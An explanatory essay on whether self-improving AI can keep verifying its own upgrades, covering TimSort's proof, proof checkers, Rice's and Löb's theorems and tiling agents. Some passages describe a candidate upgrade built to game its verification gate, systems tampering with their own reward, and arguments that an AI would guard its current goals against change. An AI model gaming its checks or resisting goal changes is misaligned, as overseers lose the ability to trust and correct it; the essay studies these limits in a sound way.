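# Can an advancing AI keep verifying itself as it grows more complex?

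## What does it mean for an AI to check itself?

Self-improving AI is software that changes its own code, training or weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a neural network's behaviour), or makes such changes in a successor. These changes, called upgrades, can crash the system or leave it running smoothly but doing something its designers never wanted. Verification means establishing that a system meets a stated requirement. A system that upgrades itself without human help has to verify the new version before switching to it.

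The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine surpassing people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so each generation could build a better one. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, sorts them by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement. It concludes that self-improvement is "only as real as its verification". The survey also finds that open-ended self-improvement is still limited on every side, partly because nobody can verify the judgements it depends on, such as what to work on and what counts as better. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) states as a law that a system can improve itself only in domains where something can check the result, and that capability determines only whether the effort would be worthwhile.

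Some people expect an AI system to debug itself and prove itself correct more reliably as it gets smarter. Others expect each upgrade to make the system harder to check, both for its makers and for itself.

### One sorting routine, checked three ways

Checking a routine that sorts a list of numbers first requires a specification, a precise statement of what the routine must do. A specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the output. For sorting, the postcondition is that no item is smaller than the one before it and that the output holds exactly the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a routine that always returned an empty list would pass.

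Testing runs the routine on chosen inputs and compares the results with the specification. This shows whether the routine is correct for those inputs, but its behavior on others has to be extrapolated. Twenty different numbers can arrive in about 2.4 quintillion orders, too many to test them all. In a review, a person or another program reads the code and judges whether it is right. A reviewer can reason about all inputs, but the conclusion depends on the reviewer's attention and skill. Formal verification produces a mathematical proof that the routine meets its specification for every input within the stated assumptions.

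TimSort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, has been through all three. Java and Android also adopted it, and de Gouw and de Boer, who set out to prove it correct, estimate that billions of machines use it. TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order, called runs, and keeps the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged in a small table. It merges runs by a rule meant to keep each one longer than the next two combined. If each run is that long, the lengths grow so fast along the table that 40 slots are enough for the longest list Java allows.

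The merging step checks only the last three runs, so it does not always restore the rule, although a comment in the Java code said it did. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, give an example with run lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. The routine merges 25 with 20 to get 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then stops because the last three runs obey the rule, with 80 greater than 45 plus 30. But 120 is less than 80 plus 45. The Java developers had already enlarged the table for mid-sized lists from 19 slots to 24 after a bug report, and had listed the problem as fixed. De Gouw and colleagues found the broken rule when they could not complete their proof. They then built a list of 67,108,864 items that needs 41 slots, and Java crashed on it. The list can be run as an ordinary test, but random testing would have been very unlikely to produce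 it.

They repaired the routine by making it check four runs, and proved the repaired version with KeY, a program for proving properties of Java code. The proof took more than two million inference steps, thousands of them done by hand. Python quickly adopted the repair. The Java developers instead kept the old merging step and adjusted some numbers around it. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) reported another error in that fix, found during an ordinary mathematical analysis of the routine's running time. Careful human review can therefore find such errors, though it had also missed a false comment for years.

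The two million steps show that the routine finishes and never crashes with an exception. They don't show that the output is in order or that it holds the same items as the input, as the team acknowledges. The postcondition in the top-level specification is just "true", so a routine that returned immediately without touching the list would satisfy it. Schmitt and Ulbrich went further with Java's other sorting routine in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*. While proving the implementation correct, they found that one of the claims written into its source code was false, so a reviewer who trusted that claim would have reached the right conclusion for a wrong reason.

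Every proof also depends on a trusted base of things it takes for granted, including the program that checks the proof, the model of the hardware, and the definitions. De Gouw and colleagues removed one language feature from the Java code and changed one path through it before starting their proof, so anyone who relies on their result for the shipped library also trusts that those edits make no difference.

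### Small checkers, and gates for upgrades

Proofs of this length are manageable because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, people and programs can search for a proof by any method, and a small program called the proof checker accepts or rejects the result. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark compares this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and says that 300 lines of Python are enough for the checking. An untrusted machine can therefore do the search, because the checker will reject a bad proof.

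Computer scientists judge a verifier by whether it is sound, meaning it never approves a bad system, and whether it is complete, meaning it never rejects a good one. Either standard is trivial to meet alone, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by approving everything. A proof checker puts soundness well ahead of completeness, so it rejects a good program if nobody has found a proof for it.

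In a self-upgrading system, the verifier acts as a gate between the old version and the new. An incomplete gate rejects some improvements, but an unsound gate is worse because it can accept a bad upgrade, which may damage the part that checks the next one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that in the fully general case, no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete, a limit similar to Rice's theorem on what algorithms can decide about arbitrary programs. Such a gate can be both if the designer bounds the evaluation and allows only finitely many proposals, but the guarantees then apply only to the bounded score.

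### The argument from computer chips

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book that appeared in 2008, gave the optimistic view its best-known form. He takes up the worry that an AI might try to modify itself and make a mistake, and answers it with the example of chip design. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and its maker cannot send out a patch afterwards, so engineers prove the design correct. People can't do this alone, because anyone who reads through an enormous proof is likely to miss an error. The theorem-proving programs of 2006 couldn't either, because the number of possible steps explodes as the search goes deeper. So they share the work. An engineer picks the next intermediate claim, a complex program finds a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks the steps. (People later used a similar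 partnership to prove seL4, the core of an operating system.)

Yudkowsky writes that a proof of ten billion steps is "just as reliable" as one of ten. Suppose a careful reader checking a proof misjudges one step in a million. The chance of a mistake is about 1 in 100,000 over ten steps, but over ten billion steps the reader will make about 10,000 mistakes. A proof checker applies the same few rules every time, so if its code is right and the hardware works correctly, it is no less reliable on a longer proof.

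Yudkowsky suggests that a "true AI" might invent large designs without getting lost in the search, as human mathematicians do, and also verify its own steps with a machine's reliability. Such a system might keep its goals stable through many self-modifications. He doesn't think the general impossibility results rule this out, because engineers never have to predict how an arbitrary design will behave. They choose designs they can understand, much as a bridge builder picks a structure whose strength can be calculated and adds a safety margin.

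He says "perhaps" and doesn't develop the idea. The part about checking steps seems to me beyond serious dispute, but deciding what the steps should prove is harder.

Yudkowsky distinguishes technical failure, where the code does not work the way its builder thinks, from philosophical failure, where the code works but the builder asked for the wrong thing. Proof protects against technical failure. Chip designers rarely face severe philosophical failures, because arithmetic already defines the right answer to a multiplication.

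### Yampolskiy's list of obstacles

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, collected the arguments on the other side. He regarded even the possibility of such software as unproven. Many of his obstacles concern checking:

- By Rice's theorem, no test can tell whether an arbitrarily chosen program has a property such as being very intelligent.
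- A new version may play better chess and worse poker, which leaves it unclear whether the change was an improvement at all.
- The system would have to test for intelligence above its own level, and nobody knows how to do that.
- The top-level structures that govern the system have no higher module to judge changes to them.
- By Löb's theorem, a sufficiently expressive formal system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent, which gets in the way of vouching for a successor.
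- If a good change is just as good when the system makes it later, the system may postpone it forever (the "procrastination paradox").
- Bugs too mild to notice may pass from version to version and build on one another, until the system malfunctions or misjudges its own upgrades.
- A complete model of itself would fill the system's whole memory and leave no room for the result.
- Understanding itself may take exponentially more intelligence as the system becomes more complex, so a system that starts out capable of complete self-analysis may lose that ability as it improves. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron's feat of lifting himself.

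The rest of the list is about improvement in general. It includes the physical limits of computation, problems that no amount of intelligence can solve, systems that tamper with their own reward, and Matt Mahoney's proof that the information content of a self-improving program grows at most with the logarithm of the number of versions.

Yampolskiy also concedes that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the trouble with Rice's theorem. Although a proof applies only to the particular code it was written for, he suspects that re-proving slightly modified code may be easier than proving something completely new. *MetaRSI / RSI2* is more pessimistic about modifications. It argues that operators read only a description of a system, and each change makes that description out of date, so the work of re-describing the system limits how fast it can improve.

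Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that any rational system will want to improve itself, because using resources more efficiently helps with almost any goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a 2008 lecture on his paper *The basic AI drives*, he added that an upgrade that subtly changed the system's goals could ruin its whole future as judged by its current standards, so it would study itself closely and think carefully before changing anything.

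Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the same danger and expects AI systems to avoid improving themselves. A system that can recognise the risk, but cannot yet align a more capable successor with its own goals, has good reason not to create one. If he is right, better verification would make upgrades safer and also remove a reason not to attempt them.

### When checking keeps pace

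Both camps are making a claim about rates of growth. Let S be the size of the system, in lines of code, say, or number of weights. Suppose a full check costs c × Sᵏ, where c and k are constants. If k is 1, doubling the system doubles the cost of checking it; if k is 2, the cost goes up fourfold, and if k is 3, eightfold. Let V be the system's checking capacity, meaning how much verification it can do per unit of time. One check then takes

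T = c × Sᵏ / V.

For small percentage changes, the growth rate of T equals k times the growth rate of S, minus the growth rate of V. Checks therefore take no longer only if checking capacity grows, in percentage terms, at least k times as fast as size. If k is 2, a system that grows by 10% a month needs about 20% more capacity each month (21% exactly). After ten doublings, the system is roughly a thousand times its original size and needs about a million times its original capacity.

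An optimist has to show that k is low or that V grows fast. Greater intelligence might help with both, through tidier designs and quicker proofs. The pessimist's case depends on showing that k is high, or that the work of verification doesn't grow as a power of S at all. Taken literally, the Munchausen obstacle implies that this work grows exponentially with S. No fixed k is then large enough, and V must grow at an ever faster rate as the system gets larger.

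A one-time reduction in the work of checking lowers c but doesn't change the condition on growth. If k is 2, a hundredfold reduction lets the system grow ten times larger, and after that the old requirement applies again. A continuing reduction has the same effect as growth in capacity. More frequent upgrades make the condition harder to meet, because each one has to be checked. If Yampolskiy's suspicion about slightly modified code is right, it would help a great deal, because when most of an old proof carries over, the work depends mainly on the size of the change.

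A check needs a specification as well as the resources to run it, and nobody has a specification that everyone accepts for an upgrade meant to make an AI reason better. The check must also be reliable enough, because the chance of missing a serious fault grows with each upgrade. If each check has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting a serious fault through, there is about a 37% chance that none gets through in 1,000 upgrades. At one in a million, that chance is 99.9%.

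## Does a smarter system have to be a more complex one?

The pessimistic view assumes that more intelligence brings more complexity. If a system could get smarter without growing, its checks would take no longer after an upgrade, whatever the value of k. But people use "complexity" for several quantities, and an upgrade can raise one while lowering another.

### Four measures of complexity

Lines of code measure the amount of program text. The number of weights measures the size of a neural network, whose training program may be quite short. The number of interacting parts depends on how engineers divide a system up as well as on how big it is. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object:

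K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for it, and |p| is the program's length in bits.

A million-digit string that repeats 01 has a very low K, because "print 01 half a million times" describes it completely. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Most strings are like the coin flips, since fewer than one in a thousand can be produced by a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

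AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, shows how far these measures can diverge. It learned by playing against itself, starting from the rules of the game and a training algorithm. Both are simple to describe, but as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the finished network takes up megabytes. If the random numbers used in training come from a fixed seed, the run is deterministic, and the network's K is hardly larger than the training program. That short description is little help in checking the network, because running the training program again would confirm where the weights came from but not whether the network will play well in a given position.

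### Can a program write one more complex than itself?

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy reports in one sentence an argument that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity (another name for K). He credits a discussion that Matt Mahoney started on SL4, a mailing list about the technological singularity. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) gave the claim without proof as one of several arguments against self-improvement. He also gave arguments in favor, including that about 10 million bits of genetic information produce a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses.

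Taken literally, the claim is false. Peter de Blanc answered it with a machine that builds a copy of itself and adds one to a model number in the copy's memory. Its descendants are all different, so there are infinitely many of them, but only finitely many machines have a K no greater than the original's. At some point, then, a machine in the series must build one more complex than itself. McCabe (2008), replying in the same thread, agreed and gave the correct theorem. If a program f turns an input x into an output f(x), then

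K(f(x)) ≤ K(f) + K(x) + c,

where c is a small constant. A machine with no input can therefore add only a few bits per generation. De Blanc's machines gain far less than that, because specifying the millionth takes only about 20 more bits than specifying the first.

A later version of the argument ties K to intelligence. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes it from a Twitter user called Anton. He defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world. He argues that a program must express more of the world's complexity to predict more of the world, so a smarter program has a higher K. To improve itself, a program would have to output one with a higher K than its own, which he considers impossible.

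According to the post, the successor's K will be no higher, but this doesn't make the successor worse. A nearly ideal reasoner can have a short program, while a bad one can have an enormous K because specifying its particular mistakes takes so much information. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred recorded points and draws straight lines between them. The other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, which takes less information and gives better predictions. Yudkowsky writes in his essay *Complexity and Intelligence* that swallowing "a bucket of random bits" would also raise a system's K.

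Another commenter suggests that Anton had in mind the shortest program that reaches a given accuracy. In that case, a more accurate program could not be shorter. But a program written by people is very unlikely to be the shortest possible for its accuracy, so it has room to improve without getting longer.

A theorem in Legg (2006), *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, is close to Anton's reasoning. It states that a program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more. This is because, for any predictor, one can build a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor predicts and is barely more complex than the predictor. Complete generality therefore requires complexity. Legg also showed that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about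 such predictors, which supports the pessimists' case. But an AI that works in one particular world does not have to learn every possible sequence, and simple predictors can handle some very complex ones. For example, a program that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that settles into endless zeros, however complicated its beginning.

K also doesn't measure running time. A commenter on the *Contra Anton* post points out that AlphaZero has almost the same K after one game of self-play as after 10²⁰, because the source code differs only in the number of games. But only the long-trained version can play well straight away. A system that learns from the world keeps taking in new data, so the K(x) term in the theorem has no fixed limit. The argument is right that a sealed system can't deduce facts it has no way to observe. Neither it nor any successor it designs could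 work out how a coin landed out of its sight.

Some recent work still draws limits on self-improvement from information theory. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) accepts that a short fixed program can generate unlimited apparent complexity, but denies that this amounts to open-ended intelligence. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue more narrowly that a model trained only to reproduce its own output has no way to distinguish an improvement from any other change. It needs an independent test, such as an experiment or a proof checker, but this requirement sets no limit on how capable a well-checked system could become.

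Limits on computing power give the premise some support. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step according to a simple rule. A model with enough computation can apply the rule repeatedly, which takes only a short program. A model with less has to learn how recurring patterns move and collide, which takes a longer program. Real systems always have limited computing power, so they may need a lot of learned structure to do difficult tasks well. By the same reasoning, extra computing power can sometimes make a simpler solution practical.

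### Hall and the complexity barrier

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examined the broader view that no machine can improve itself without limit. Its proponents call the opposite belief the "bootstrap fallacy" and can point to decades of failure. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but they stopped making progress after a promising start.

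Hall replies that these failures may only show that the machines fell below some threshold of generality. His preferred counterexample is the scientific community, which keeps learning with no visible upper bound even though every scientist has limits. He also cites evolution. Each new structure enlarges the space of possible next steps, which should have stalled the search at single-celled life, but more complex life still evolved.

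Neither example shows that a system can verify itself as it grows. Evolution tests variants only by whether they survive, and many die. Science comes closer, because researchers with different biases can correct one another. Hall expects that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

Hall briefly mentions the "complexity barrier" and credits it to the mathematician John von Neumann. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes von Neumann's own account, in which a machine can build others at least as complex as itself only if it exceeds a critical size. Smaller machines can build only machines simpler than themselves. Von Neumann's barrier is therefore a minimum that a system has to pass, whereas Yampolskiy's Munchausen obstacle is a ceiling that it might hit later.

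Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine gets past the barrier by carrying a description of itself on a tape. Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea to build a program that runs its own source code inside a simulated computer. This weakens Yampolskiy's objection that a complete self-model would fill the system's memory. The objection holds for a copy of everything in memory, but the program's text may take up only a small part of that memory.

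### What happens to software as people change it

Meir Lehman began studying the growth of large programs at IBM in 1969. According to the 1996 version of his second law, a program becomes more complex and harder to develop as people change it, unless somebody works to keep the complexity down. He applied the law only to programs that deal with people or the outside world, where requirements keep changing. A routine with a fixed specification, such as sorting, can be correct and finished, but a general-purpose AI clearly belongs with the programs whose requirements keep changing.

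*The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed four decades of evidence on Lehman's laws. The laws that useful programs must keep changing and growing held up in every study of open-source software it compared. There was much less support for the second law, which states that a program becomes more complex as it changes unless developers work to prevent it. Pirzada's 1988 thesis on Unix found that the commercial versions grew more slowly over time, as Lehman predicted, while the growth of the academic versions accelerated. Of nine sets of results on open-source software, eight contradicted the second law at least in part. In Linux, the average number of independent paths through a function fell, although this was because developers kept adding small functions.

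Many of these studies measured only size, and treated accelerating growth as a sign that complexity was not slowing development. This evidence is indirect, because a project that attracts more programmers can grow faster even as its code gets worse. The word "unless" also makes the law hard to refute, since a fall in complexity may just mean that somebody worked to reduce it. Even so, the record counts against the idea that complexity always becomes unmanageable as software grows. The outcome seems to depend largely on how much effort goes into controlling complexity, and a self-improving system could devote some of its own effort to that.

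In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, described the structure that such work should aim for. He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. People can then study each group more or less on its own.

If any two of a system's 1,000 parts might interact, a checker has 499,500 pairs to consider. If the parts are instead arranged in groups of ten, the groups in clusters of ten, and the ten clusters in one system, there are 111 units. Each unit has ten components and therefore 45 pairs, for a total of 4,995. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the pairs in the unstructured system but only about doubles them in the structured one.

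This saving is real only if the weak connections are as harmless as they look. TimSort's bug was in one such connection. Its table of run lengths was large enough only if the merging step always followed its rule, and the merging step sometimes broke it.

### Which upgrades make checking harder?

Yampolskiy separates hardware improvements, which mostly make a system faster, from new algorithms, which can make it better at improving itself. *Levels of AI self improvement* also covers learning, changes to goals, and virtual organizations. For verification, the important difference between these upgrades is how much of an earlier check still holds afterward.

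| Upgrade | Effect on complexity | What needs a new check | Does it support the premise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster or larger hardware | Code and weights stay the same | The hardware, and any limits on time or input size | No |
| Many cooperating copies | K hardly changes, but interactions multiply | How the copies affect one another | Yes |
| A faster equivalent algorithm | Can go up or down | Whether the results match the old ones | Not in general |
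| More code | More lines and usually more interactions | The new code and everything it touches | Yes, though good structure limits the effect |
| Retrained weights | The number of weights may stay the same | The behavior of the whole network | Not by itself |

More hardware can undermine earlier tests even if the program hasn't changed. The TimSort crash needed a list of 67 million items, so a computer with too little memory could not have triggered it. A proof for lists of every length would still hold on the bigger machine. Copies raise a different problem because a billion PCs can interact in ways that one cannot, though McCabe observes that together they probably have a K within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's.

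A faster equivalent algorithm has a ready-made specification, since it must give the same output as the old one for every input. That makes it an attractive upgrade for a cautious system, but the gains tend to run out. Yampolskiy describes a program that optimizes other programs for speed and is then run on its own code. It might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

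Retraining can change every weight at once, so no part of the old check automatically carries over, and researchers have no general way to tell from the new weights how the system will behave. A system that improves mainly by retraining may therefore need a complete new check after every upgrade, even if it has not grown.

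## Does Rice's theorem rule out self-verification?

The first obstacle on Yampolskiy's list was a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice showed that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that programs cannot check programs, which is a broader claim.

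A semantic property concerns what a program does when it runs, not how its text is written, so two programs that behave identically either both have the property or both lack it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem applies to "never deletes its own backup" if a program's behavior includes the commands it issues, but not to "contains the word *delete*", which can be checked by searching the text.

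### The proof, with a backup

The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is undecidable. If a program H always gave the right answer, somebody could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it gets its own text as input. D would then run forever if H outputs "stops", and stop otherwise. When D gets its own text as input, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D.

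Suppose next that a program C could tell, for every program, whether it ever deletes its own backup. C would then solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program A and any input i.
2. Write a new program T with two instructions. The first runs A on i inside a simulation, where A's commands cannot touch any real files. The second deletes T's backup.
3. If A stops on i, T goes on to delete the backup. If A runs forever, T never reaches the deletion.
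4. Give the text of T to C. If C answers "never deletes", A runs forever. If C answers "deletes", A stops.

T is quick to write and never has to be run, so C would answer a question that no algorithm can answer. C therefore cannot exist. The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property. A program that runs forever and does nothing either has the property or lacks it, and T's second instruction only has to start a program for which the opposite is true.

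### What "every program" means

C has to be right about every possible T. For example, A could search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds any. T would then delete its backup only if the theorem were false. The theorem is true, so T never deletes its backup, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. A checker that worked for every program would have settled the question automatically, along with every other conjecture that a single counterexample could refute.

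The impossibility depends on requiring one checker to handle every program. Any proposed checker will misjudge some program or never finish judging it, and patching the checker to handle that program leaves others it fails on. But the theorem does not make any particular program uncheckable. De Gouw and colleagues proved that their repaired TimSort never crashes with an exception, which is a semantic property of one program. The theorem also does not show how often an engineer, or an AI system designing its own upgrade, would run into a program that is hard to check.

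### Choosing programs that can be checked

A designer can avoid the odd programs by choosing what to write. To protect the backup, for example, a designer could allow deletions only through one routine that refuses to delete that file. A checker reads the program's text and rejects it if it contains a deletion command anywhere else. If the routine works and nothing else can remove files, the checker is sound. It is incomplete, however, because it rejects the Fermat program, which would not have deleted the backup.

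Type systems work this way. The Java compiler rejects a program that stores the text "five" in a variable meant for whole numbers, even if that line of code never runs. Programmers put up with these false alarms because they can usually rewrite the line.

How much incompleteness matters depends on whether a rejected safe program has an acceptable rewrite. In the backup example, it always does. Any program that never deletes its backup can be rewritten to send all its deletions through the guarded routine. The guard blocks no deletions, so the rewritten program does exactly what the original did. The restriction therefore excludes some ways of writing programs but doesn't exclude any safe behavior.

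For other properties, such as finishing on every input, a designer who uses only programs that the checker accepts loses some real capabilities, although they may not be ones that anybody wants. Suppose a checker accepts only programs that always finish. If we list the accepted programs in order, we can define a function that runs the nth program on the number n and adds one to the result. A program that always finishes can compute this function, but no program on the list does, because on the number n, the nth program's answer is one less than the function's.

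Like a designer, an AI system that writes its own upgrades can write each one together with its proof, set a time limit, and try a different upgrade if it finds no proof in time. It will discard some good upgrades this way. Computability theory can't determine whether those include the important ones, because that depends on the upgrades themselves. This approach helps much less when nobody writes the upgrade line by line, as with retrained weights.

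The other common reply is that real computers are finite, whereas Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. Without outside input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. A checker could in principle follow it until then. But 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the check may still take too much computation to carry out.

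### The theorem applied to upgrades

Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas directly to self-improving AI. In the impossibility proof in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The old system scores 0. The candidate upgrade contains a copy of the gate and has access to its own text, which a theorem of Stephen Kleene's makes possible. It runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

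This result adds to Rice's theorem a concrete example of a candidate that games its evaluator. The paper also shows that the same failure affects a search program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and a gate that makes random choices and may err up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes such a candidate harder to build, but one still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person.

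All of this assumes that candidates may run for any length of time. Bounded evaluation, in which the gate stops each candidate after T steps, restores the guarantees. Running the gate takes more than T steps, so the troublesome candidate, which runs the gate inside itself, will time out and score 0.

Time limits cause a different fault, even without trickery. Suppose a system does ten tasks correctly but too slowly to beat the limit. It scores 0 on the gate's test, although its true score, which ignores speed, is 10. Each upgrade makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five upgrades, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, though the gate was right about the measured score every time. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

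A system that accepts only proved upgrades avoids this drift if the proofs concern the true score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* treats this design separately, using Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as its example, and finds it sound but bound to miss infinitely many real improvements. These omissions are less serious than they sound under the paper's simple score. Proving an improvement requires showing that the old system scores 0, and there may be no proof of that if the old system runs forever. Showing that the new system scores 1 only requires running it. A gate that required a new system only to be at least as good as the old one could therefore accept every new system that scores 1, the maximum. This shortcut would not work for open-ended scores, which have no maximum.

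In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a much stronger claim. He argues that no verifier of a general AI can be sound, complete and tractable, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. He accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed system on one finite machine, though in the worst case this would take an infeasible amount of computation. A guarantee covering every possible finite machine is undecidable, by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. But a gate for upgrades has to check one new version on the machine that will run it, and a gate that requires proofs is already incomplete. The conflict between soundness, completeness and tractability therefore doesn't rule out such a gate, although the proofs may still take a lot of computation.

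Gumbau Mezquita then lets the system change. He models self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each system into its successor, and shows that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether the rule will preserve its safety. This is Rice's theorem again, because "the next change makes no difference to its safety" is itself a semantic property. The result needs two assumptions:

- The rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one.
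- If two systems behave alike, their successors also behave alike.

A gate that accepts only upgrades with a proof of safety violates the first assumption, provided its trusted base is sound. It can easily violate the second too, if it upgrades one program but leaves an equivalent one unchanged because only the first came with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting the permitted changes can take a system outside his theorem, while reducing its capacity for self-improvement. Systems that must attach proofs have to forgo safe actions whose proofs are too long, and pause while the checker works.

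He nevertheless concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This does not follow. Suppose a system learns new skills every day but always sends its deletions through the guarded routine, which no upgrade may alter. One short proof then covers every version of the system. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because it only rules out an algorithm that works for all systems.

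His argument against using one AI to supervise another has a similar gap. He reasons that a supervisor weaker than the AI can inspect only a limited sample of its behavior, and that a supervisor strong enough to do better is just as hard to verify as the AI. This fairly describes supervision by testing, but a small proof checker avoids the problem because it checks a proof about all inputs instead of sampling behavior.

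*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a related argument about generality, which it defines by performance across a distribution of tasks, including unseen ones. It argues that an agent with a limited computing budget has no general procedure for certifying that it, or its successor, is general in this sense, and it calls self-improvement schemes that depend on such a certificate "ill-posed". A system doesn't need the certificate if it only proves something narrower, such as that a new routine gives the same answers as the old one.

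### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

There is one result that does reach a system that accepts only proved upgrades. Let S be a formal system strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "S has a proof of P". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that

if S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

The formula □P → P means "if P has a proof, then P is true". S can prove this formula only for statements P that it can already prove, even though it seems like something any sound system should be able to prove about itself. For example, if S could prove the formula for 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1.

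Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose S proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to S as an axiom. The enlarged system can prove that S has no proof of P. It can therefore prove its own consistency, because adding "P is false" leads to a contradiction only if S proves P. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent, so S proves P.

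Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, worked out what this means for an AI that builds its own successors. They wanted agents that approve building very similar agents with the same goals, generation after generation, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose version 1 acts only when it has proved an action safe, and is considering handing over to version 2, which follows the same policy with the same axioms. Version 1 cannot work out in advance everything version 2 will do, especially if version 2 is smarter. It therefore needs a general argument that version 2 will take only actions it has proved safe, that whatever version 2 proves is true, and that its actions will therefore be safe. The second step is □P → P, for every P of the form "this action is safe", and Löb's theorem prevents version 1 from proving it.

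The obstacle arises even if version 2 is an exact copy of version 1, so avoiding strange programs does not remove it. Version 1 could approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so the system would lose reasoning power with every upgrade.

How serious this is depends on what version 1 has to prove. A proof that all of version 2's deletions pass through the guarded routine is about version 2's code and doesn't rely on version 2's future proofs being true. A designer can also fix the proof checker permanently and judge its soundness from outside, so that the system never has to prove it. The difficulty arises when version 1 has to approve a new proof checker at least as strong as its own, or a successor that will design further successors by methods version 1 can't foresee. To trust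 the millionth version, version 1 needs a general reason to believe that each version reasons correctly about the next. The obvious reason is that their proof methods are sound, but version 1 cannot prove this.

Logicians have found several partial ways around this. Weaver (2013) reports in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that the tiling paper contains two constructions of an endless sequence of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. Weaver offers another, which adds to the formal system a notion of what an agent may rightly assert, separate from what it can prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two logics that avoid the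 problem.

Another approach gives up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, choosing the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the simpler version, the agent picks its whole plan in a single computation, so it doesn't have to trust a later self. In the more realistic version, it decides case by case, and the first proof assumes that its separate decisions never work against one another. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They then try weaker assumptions, and present all their results as sketches. Even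 a finished theorem would show that an agent's properties persist, which is useful only if those properties are good.

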